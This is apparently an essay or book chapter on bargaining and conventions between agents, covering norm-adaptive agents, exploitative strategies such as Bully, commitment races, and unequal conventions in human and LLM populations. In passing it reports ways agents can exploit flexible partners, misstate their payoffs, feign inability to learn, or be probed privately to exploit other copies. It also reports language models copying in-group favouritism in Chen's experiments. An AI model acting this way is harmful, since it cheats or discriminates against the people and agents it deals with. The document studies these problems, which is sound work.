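Stastny and colleagues tested the danger by training agents to play several small games. One training method adapts an algorithm by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) that generalises tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates until its partner defects, then responds in kind. With this method, the agent learns one way of behaving that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner. It starts with the first, switches to the second when it detects a defection, and later returns to cooperating.

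Agents with this training cooperated well with separately trained partners in games with a single obvious cooperative outcome, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In games like Ann and Ben's, they did slightly worse in cross-play when both agents had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. A second method, which doesn't use an explicit welfare function, also failed in cross-play because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

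In one of the games, two agents collected coins on a grid. They got the largest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one agent more than the other, so an agent that cared about inequality sometimes took a coin that only it could collect. Its partner, which aimed for the largest total, treated this as cheating and punished it.

To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The new algorithm, which they call norm-adaptive, works as follows:

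1. The agent picks one welfare function from its set, at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different acceptable welfare function, the agent picks again from its set.
3. If the partner's behaviour doesn't fit any of them, the agent punishes it as before.

The table shows how well pairs of separately trained agents did in the coin game, where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result under one of the two rules:

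| First agent accepts | Second accepts only the largest total | Second accepts only less inequality | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The rules clashed badly in only one direction, probably because in the other direction each agent's rule had it ask for less than its partner would give. Where they clashed, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69.

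This is early evidence from 2021. The games were tiny, the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and the researchers supplied both welfare functions by hand. They also discarded agents that had learned an outcome other than the one their welfare function recommended. No one seems to have published a direct replication with modern language models.

The closest later test, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), suggests otherwise. Language models negotiated with one another, and when their goals conflicted most, a pair made up of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini achieved 79.8% of the possible joint gains, compared with 68.2% and 63.7% for pairs of the same model. So agents from different developers don't always do worse together. But these models could talk and hadn't been given different ideas of fairness, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had.

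### Why a flexible agent can lose

Flexibility helps if the partner's behaviour is fixed. Suppose Ann always goes to Bach. If Ben always goes to Stravinsky, both get nothing, but if he goes to Bach too, he gets 1 and she gets 4. Stastny and colleagues point out more generally that accepting more welfare functions never hurts either player, provided that the partner doesn't change.

But Ann may change if she knows that Ben is flexible. Suppose that before they start going out, each of them decides whether to insist on a favourite concert or be flexible. Two flexible players pick a concert at random each week until they match, then keep to that concert. They waste one week on average and are equally likely to end up at either, so over a long period they average about 3 and 1.5:

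| | Ben insists | Ben is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Ann insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Choosing whether to insist or be flexible is a game of Chicken. Each player does better to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. The conflict over which concert to attend has become a conflict over who should adapt.

If Ann knows that Ben will adapt, she insists on her own preference, and he gets 1. If she knew that he couldn't adapt, she would go to Stravinsky, and he would get 2. His flexibility therefore leaves him with 1 less and her with 2, so she has exploited it. He is worse off because she knows that he adapts, which makes it safe for her to be stubborn.

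Ben still does better with flexibility than in the mixed equilibrium of the original game, where he averages 0.67 and Ann averages 1.33. In the mixed equilibrium of the new game, each player insists one third of the time, and both average exactly twice as much, 2.67 for Ann and 1.33 for Ben. Even if Ann is stubborn, Ben gets 1.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design can't remove this trade-off. Going to Stravinsky every week is an equilibrium because Ann gets nothing if she goes to Bach alone. If Ben would follow her to Bach, she can get 4 instead of 2 by going there, so the equilibrium breaks down. Ben can prevent this by refusing to follow her, but then he will fail to coordinate with Ann if she sincerely thinks they should choose the option with the largest total.

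Their proof limits what two such players can achieve. Suppose Ann plays her part of the Bach equilibrium and Ben plays his part of the Stravinsky one. Ann can't average more than 2, because otherwise she would gain by abandoning her part of the Stravinsky equilibrium. For the same reason, Ben can't average more than 1. Together they average at most 3, although either concert would give them at least 4. They may do much worse if each permanently punishes any departure from his or her own rule, because each then ends up with no more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to.

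### Stubborn strategies

Long before Stastny and colleagues' work, Littman and Stone (2001) built an agent that takes advantage of flexible partners, which they called Bully in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. For each of its options, Bully works out how a partner that always plays its best response would react. It then picks the option that gives it the highest payoff after that reaction, and never changes. In the asymmetric concert game, a Bully in Ann's place would always go to Bach, and one in Ben's place would always go to Stravinsky.

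Littman and Stone paired Bully with simple learning programs that estimated from experience which action scored best. The programs played 30,000 rounds of a version of Chicken. If both players yield, they get 3 each, and if neither yields, they get 1 each. If only one yields, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Bully averaged about 3.4 and its partner about 1.5. When two learners played each other, they mostly averaged about 2.5.

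They also tested a strategy called Godfather. It offers a deal that is better for both players than what each could guarantee alone, and keeps to the deal as long as the partner does. Otherwise, it holds the partner to the minimum the partner could guarantee itself. With a learner that could remember its own last move, Godfather averaged 2.95 because both players yielded almost all the time. A stubborn leader earned about 0.4 more than a fair one, while its partner earned at least about 0.8 less.

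Stubbornness harms a flexible partner only when the two players prefer different outcomes, so Bully was harmless in a game where both liked the same outcome best. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 2. When two of the simplest learners played each other, they averaged only 1.4 because they often got stuck defecting. When one of them played Bully, which always cooperated, both players averaged almost 3.

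Littman and Stone write that in Chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid". A player who seems unable to learn will get her way, so two clever players may each pretend they can't learn. An agent can also be stubborn for no strategic reason, as GPT-4 seems to have been, and a partner who adapted to it would still have lost out.

Some language models err in the opposite direction. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a trading game in which language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while statistical agents that pursued the largest gain often rejected offers. The two kinds of agent could reach similar total gains, so comparing only their totals would not show how differently they bargained.

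### Races to commit

If the first player to commit gets the better deal, each has a reason to commit quickly. The nonprofit Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, calls this a commitment race. In the classic example, from the game of Chicken, one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, who must then swerve to avoid a crash. If both drivers do this at the same time, neither can swerve and they crash.

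Racing to commit is dangerous because the earlier a player commits, the less she knows about what the other has done. Suppose Ann and Ben each program an agent to insist, and neither learns of the other's program until the agents meet. They get 0 each, the worst outcome for both.

The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that openness could help or hurt. If a country can watch its rival, it may discover a dangerous commitment before the rival completes it. But a commitment can only influence a rival who knows about it, so openness can also make commitments more tempting.

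An agent that is good at predicting its partner is at a disadvantage in such a race because it will notice that the partner has committed and yield to avoid a crash. An agent that is bad at prediction may miss the commitment and crash, but a partner who expects this has less reason to commit.

### Steering the coin and the argument

Even a player who never insists can take advantage of a flexible partner by influencing what the partner adapts to. In the original game, where each player gets 3 at their favourite concert and 2 at the other, Ann might supply the coin that decides where they go. If it lands on Bach, her favourite, with probability p, Ben averages 3 − p. That is at least 2 however biased the coin is, compared with 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium. Once the coin has landed, he can't do better than follow it. Aumann observes that any mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium,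 so a correlated equilibrium isn't necessarily fair.

People may not resist such a bias. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurz and colleagues (2017), in which giving one player a better chance of being favoured had little effect on whether players followed the suggestions. Schelling similarly thought that the white line dividing a road could be far off centre before drivers on the narrower side would gain by ignoring it.

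An agent that accepts any reasonable welfare function may accept whichever one its partner proposes, so Ann and Ben can each propose the one that suits them. In the asymmetric game, Ben could also exaggerate his payoffs. If he claimed to value both concerts three times as much as he does, he would appear to get 3 from Bach and 6 from Stravinsky. The total would then be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so an agent that maximised the total would choose Stravinsky.

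The rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky are immune to this trick, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the result. But they still depend on how much each player prefers one concert to the other, and a player can lie about that too. Still, when Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues let people in a Battle of the Sexes talk about their private preferences before playing, about 80% of what the players revealed was true (*Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, 2025). It's unclear whether AI agents acting for competing owners would be as honest.

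### Protecting a flexible agent

The simplest protection is to give in only some of the time. If Ben gives in to a stubborn Ann with probability c in the asymmetric game, she averages 4c by insisting, compared with about 3 by being flexible, so she does worse by insisting when c is below 3/4. But when Ann can't adapt, Ben averages c instead of 1, so keeping c below 3/4 loses him more than a quarter of what he could have had.

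This works only if Ann expects Ben to refuse to follow her. He still gains by following her on any single evening, so his refusal is credible only if his owner has built it into him or he has a reason to care about later evenings.

Ben can also limit which outcomes he accepts. Stastny and colleagues suggest rejecting any outcome that no impartial welfare function would choose, such as one that gives two players 1 and 11 when they could have had 15 and 10. This filter protects him from absurd demands but not from Ann, because Bach gives the largest total payoff and so an impartial welfare function could choose it.

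A flexible agent could instead punish stubborn partners, as Godfather does. Punishment also lowers the punisher's own reward, so Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for behaviour that punishes the other player enough while keeping that loss as small as possible. A self-driving car that always gave way would encourage people to cut in front of it, so it might need such a strategy. But punishment needs careful targeting, because in the coin game an agent punished a partner that was only following a different idea of fairness.

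Reputation can make refusal worthwhile. Each time Ben refuses to follow a stubborn partner, he gets 0 instead of 1. Each later partner who hears of this and decides to be flexible gives him about 1.5 instead of 1. He gains overall if each refusal persuades more than two later partners. But a reputation for stubbornness is just as useful to Ann, since partners who have heard of it will give way to her at once.

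Reputation may work differently for AI systems because many copies of the same model can be in use at once. People can learn from one copy how the others will behave. Someone with access to the model can also test it privately, find out how quickly it gives in, and use that against another copy.

Flexible players do well if they can choose their partners. Suppose each player is equally likely to be in Ann's position or Ben's. Two flexible players average 2.25 each, and two stubborn players get nothing. When a stubborn player meets a flexible one, the stubborn one averages 3 and the flexible one 1.5. If players meet at random, stubborn players do better than flexible ones as long as fewer than one third of the others are stubborn. If flexible players can recognise and choose one another, they still average 2.25, and the stubborn players are left with each other and get nothing.

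There is some evidence that selection of this kind helps. According to *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that independent agents moved towards equal splits when market mechanisms selected for them. The same paper reports that training agents only to maximise their own reward led to lopsided results in a bargaining game. But agents can't always choose their partners, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road.

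The remaining option is for the owners to agree on a rule before their agents meet. In the asymmetric game, this is easiest if they don't know which position each agent will be in. If both positions are equally likely, an owner expects 2.5 from always choosing Bach, 2.25 from the coin, and 2 from always choosing Stravinsky. Both owners then have reason to choose Bach, which has the largest total, although a cautious one might prefer the certain 2 from Stravinsky.

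If the owners know their positions, they disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the concert. But they may now have time to bargain, and if the payoffs are in money, Ann's owner can offer compensation. If they choose Bach and Ann's owner pays Ben's owner 1, Ann's side ends up with 3 and Ben's with 2. Compared with either the coin or Stravinsky, this leaves one side better off and the other no worse off.

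They can also agree on a lottery that reflects their bargaining strength. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 10, one country would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 2. War would give them 5 and 1 on average, while letting one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory would give them 7 and 3. The lottery preserves the stronger country's advantage, but the loser must still honour the result.

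Talking just before the game is a weaker substitute. When only one player can send a message, she usually gets the larger share. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), language models coordinated less often in a repeated Battle of the Sexes when they could talk, although the researchers ran few repetitions of this game.

Agreeing on a rule in advance is also hardest when one side benefits most from having no rule. A company whose agents act only for landlords knows which side they will be on. If tenants' agents already adapt well, the company has little reason to agree to a fairer rule.

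## Conventions that favour one group across a population

Landlords and tenants in a city each deal with a few people from the other side, remember how it went and adjust. These dealings can produce a convention for dividing the gains from renting without anyone choosing it, and that convention can leave one side with less for a very long time.

### How two groups settle on unequal shares

Suppose two people have 10 to divide, and each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The pairs 5 and 5, 6 and 4, and 4 and 6 are all Nash equilibria.

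If everyone looks alike, a population may settle on 5 each, or it may get stuck with two-thirds of people demanding 4 and one-third demanding 6. A demand of 6 then succeeds two times in three and earns 4 on average, the same as a demand of 4, while a demand of 5 earns only 3.33. Nobody gains by changing their demand, although five meetings in nine waste some or all of the money.

Now suppose that half the people wear blue and half wear green, and that everyone remembers what each colour has demanded. Demanding 5 from a Blue yields more than demanding 4 only if fewer than one Blue in five demands 6. A Green who has recently met a few Blues who demanded 6 therefore does best to demand 4. Blues who notice this do best to demand 6, which confirms what the Greens expected. Once this pattern has spread, a Green who demands 5 from a Blue gets nothing, and a Blue who demands 5 from a Green gets 5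 instead of 6.

The Greens get 4 each time, which is 1 less than an equal split would give them but no less than they averaged when the population was stuck. Whether being able to read the colours leaves them worse off depends on whether the population would otherwise have settled on an equal split or stayed stuck.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated this process with demands of 30%, 50% and 70%. Each agent remembered what its recent partners had demanded and usually made the demand that would have done best against them, but sometimes chose at random. In the main runs there were 50 dark agents and 50 light ones, alike in every other way. Some runs ended in equal shares. In one that did not, after about 225 meetings per agent, agents split equally with others of their own colour, but dark agents took 70% when they met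 light ones.

Axtell and colleagues also showed that equal shares prevail in the very long run, because random choices are less likely to undo an equal convention than an unequal one. But in a version with ten agents and no colours, a population stuck in conflict took more than 100,000 rounds to reach equal shares when each agent remembered 13 partners, and the wait grew exponentially with the length of memory. Escapes from the unequal convention between colours were too rare to measure.

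Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model with agents that track how much each demand has earned them instead of what their partners did. In this version, a population reinforces whatever bias it starts with and keeps it for a long time, so the model explains the persistence of discrimination better than its origin.

### Why people notice group labels at all

People might avoid this by ignoring colours, but labels are often useful. When two people dance, one has to lead and the other follow. Two strangers who each choose a role at random succeed half the time, while a rule that the older one leads always works. The dealers who assigned rooms by alphabetical order solved the same kind of problem.

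The philosopher Cailin O'Connor builds on this in her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that societies tend to develop gender roles because the roles help people do complementary jobs, but that which gender does which job is a matter of convention. The second half of the book is about how people divide what they produce together, for which they can use the categories they already have.

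Unequal power makes the result less arbitrary. Suppose a Blue who fails to reach a deal still gets 2 from elsewhere, while a Green gets nothing. A Blue should then demand 6 rather than 4 if more than half of Greens demand 4. Without that 2, the share would have to exceed two-thirds. Blues will therefore learn to make high demands more readily than Greens, even if both are equally good at learning.

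### Why the smaller group may get less

Group sizes alone can also affect which group a convention favours. In a population of 90 Blues and 10 Greens who meet at random, a Green meets a Blue 91% of the time, while a Blue meets a Green only 10% of the time. Greens therefore learn to deal with Blues much faster than Blues learn to deal with Greens.

Learning fast is a disadvantage here because the lowest demand earns the most at the start. Against someone equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, demanding 4 earns 4 on average, demanding 5 earns 3.33 and demanding 6 earns 2. The Greens quickly learn to demand 4, and by the time the Blues have adjusted, the best response to a Green is to demand 6.

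Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, called this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the better deal. In his simulations, two groups of equal size reached an equal split nearly 60% of the time, and each group came out ahead in about half of the remaining runs. When the smaller group made up 1% of the population, it ended up demanding 4 from the majority in about 62% of runs, and the reverse happened in fewer than 7%.

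The harm is also concentrated. With 90 Blues and 10 Greens, each Green gets on average about 0.9 less per meeting than under equal shares, while each Blue gets about 0.1 more, which a Blue might hardly notice.

But fast learners don't always lose. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, a demand of 8 earns more against an unpredictable partner than the safe demand of 2. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found that the smaller group does slightly better than the larger one in this case. Bruner found the same in Battle of the Sexes. When nobody knows what to expect, going to your own favourite place is the best choice, so the fast learners settle on theirs and the slow ones eventually join them. A minority of 5% got its favourite in more than 64% of runs.

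O'Connor argues that real conditions often favour the majority. In her simulations, the minority did worse when people disliked risk, since a small but certain share then looks better. It also did worse when people began by making high demands of outsiders. With possible demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90%, the majority took the larger share in about 20% of runs when people did not start this way, and in about 85% when everyone did.

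The convention depends on which side adapts faster, and that side need not be the weaker one. In a model of how scientists share credit, *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) finds that senior researchers can end up giving first authorship to junior ones. The seniors lose more when a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and accept the less favourable rule.

Experimenters tested the effect of group size on 112 people, in sessions of eight. Two of the eight played in every round, each against one of the other six, so they gained experience three times as fast. Players could demand only 4 or 6, and did not know that there were two groups. The groups behaved alike at first, but in the last 20 of 100 rounds the smaller group demanded 4 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the larger group. The smaller group was more accommodating in only nine of the 14 sessions, so this is suggestive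 evidence of a modest effect.

All these models assume that people can tell the groups apart, keep separate expectations about each, and pursue their own interest. The results depend heavily on the first assumption. In one of Bruner's simulations, with a minority of 25%, the disadvantage disappeared if people misjudged a partner's group more than about 5% of the time. The models also leave out talk, organisation, law and violence. *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games* (2019) questions whether they can describe American slavery, which slaveholders upheld by extreme violence. Axtell and colleagues accept that coercion can also create classes. Their model shows that classes can form without coercion, but not that any actual inequality did.

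### The battle of the railway gauges

Technical standards can divide people, because everyone gains from a common standard but someone has to give up their own. In the 1840s, most British railway companies laid their rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The Great Western Railway used a gauge of just over 7 feet, which its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought better for speed. At Gloucester, where the two systems met, passengers and goods had to change trains.

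A royal commission ran trials in which the broad-gauge engines performed better, but it recommended the narrower gauge, which had about 1,900 miles of track against about 270 miles of broad gauge. An Act of 1846 made the narrower gauge the rule for new passenger lines, with some exceptions. The Great Western did not convert the last of its broad-gauge track until 1892.

Like Bruner's minority, the smaller network had more reason to give way, because journeys across the boundary made up a larger share of its traffic than of the larger network's. It was also cheaper overall for the smaller network to convert. But the companies that kept their track benefited too, so under Van Parijs's rule for the cost of learning a language, they would have paid part of the cost of conversion.

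Every engineer in this dispute knew both gauges, and the difficulty was the cost of changing, not anyone's skill at finding conventions. Here, too, Parliament made the final choice, whereas the models include no one who could make it.

### Populations of AI agents

Köster and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem with learning agents in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). In their experiment, 24 agents gathered berries and could replant them in another colour. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same colour, so all the agents did best if they agreed on one. Each agent got a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and different groups had different favourites.

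The agents established conventions even though they learned by trial and error, with no model of one another's reasoning. Some ended up planting a colour they liked less. Like Ben at the Bach concert, they got the smaller reward but did better than they would have without agreement.

Language models can form conventions without being trained to. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, in which randomly chosen pairs gain points if they name the same thing and lose points if they don't. Populations of 24 copies of a model chose among ten letters. Each copy saw only its own last five rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population. Every population still came to use a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

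Some letters became the convention far more often than others. Two of the four models already favoured some of the ten letters on their first move, but a bias could also develop with experience in a model that started without one. Llama 3.1 70B, given only Q and M, chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is indistinguishable from chance. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like these led whole populations to settle on M.

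The letters are equally good for everyone, so this harms nobody. But if one of two conventions favoured landlords, a population of agents might drift towards it even though each agent looked neutral when tested alone.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see what share of the population it would take to overturn a settled convention. In experiments with people, the share was about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. In one model, the weaker convention collapsed without any of these agents.

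Two follow-ups show that the threshold can vary for the same model. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues found one pair of conventions where a committed group of 3% could move the population from one to the other, but moving it back took more than 63%. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents using the recorded habits of four models. In the network with the most uneven connections, the typical threshold was 3% if the committed agents had the most connections, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest.

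These studies used small or old models and conventions that were worth the same to everyone. Models may also have read about such games in their training data, a criticism that Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, discusses. Chen's experiments used newer models and tested unequal treatment directly. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups could divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other, or keep some for themselves. Chen wrote the history that each agent saw, so that it showed one of three patterns. The table gives the points for the agent's own group minus those for the other group:

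| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most models copied whatever they had seen, including a pattern that worked against their own group. In related tests, they applied what they had seen to strangers with the same label. The task didn't reward matching the pattern, so this is a habit of conforming rather than a calculated response. The habit preserves equality as readily as inequality. When GPT-6 Astra agents built their own history, they split the points equally from the start and almost never stopped.

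### Whether better convention-finding entrenches or undoes the convention

Agents that are better at finding conventions should settle on any convention sooner, whether it is fair or not. In Chen's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism reached its full strength after two rounds of seeing groups favour themselves, while GPT-4.1's was still growing after ten.

Once an unequal convention exists, the effect depends on who has the skill. Return to the Blues who demand 6 and the Greens who demand 4. A Green who is good at finding conventions will see that 4 is the best reply and ask for it every time. Suppose instead that some Greens insist on 5. A Blue who demands 6 now gets it only from the others, so settling for 5 pays better once more than a sixth of Greens insist. The same calculation for other shares gives:

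| Convention | Cost of each refusal | Gain per meeting if it succeeds | Share of the disfavoured group that must insist on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
| 8 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 38% |

As the convention becomes more unequal, each Green would gain more if it ended and loses less by refusing, but more Greens have to refuse to end it. Each Green would also prefer that the others do the refusing. A group of perfect followers never starts refusing, so skill among the Greens helps to keep the convention in place. Skilled Blues can help to end it, because a Blue who notices the refusals has a selfish reason to ask for less.

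A Blue who notices changes can still be misled by a mistake if she remembers only a few meetings. Suppose each Green asks for 5 by mistake 5% of the time. A Blue who remembers five meetings will see at least one such demand 23% of the time, and one in five is enough to make her settle for 5. A Blue who remembers 20 meetings needs to see four, which happens less than 2% of the time. A longer memory gives her a more accurate picture of the convention and makes her less likely to change what she asks for.

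O'Connor connects this with earlier work by Peyton Young and Edoardo Gallo. Young proved that, in a similar model, the group with the shorter memory gets the smaller share in the long run. Gallo found that the less well-connected group does worse, both in theory and in an experiment with people. A group can gain from knowing more about what others do, even though it may lose by reacting to them faster. For example, a landlords' association that records every lease has this advantage over tenants who each remember only their own.

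The same reasoning applies to a company whose agents share a record of every negotiation, if they deal with people who don't share one. This is still a prediction from models. No experiment with people or AI systems seems to have made one group better at finding conventions and then measured how long an unequal convention lasted.

Chen's results suggest that an agent can recognise a convention without upholding it. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its group's example when the group was generous to outsiders, but mostly declined to do so when the group favoured itself. If the Blues behaved like that, the Greens wouldn't have to refuse anything.
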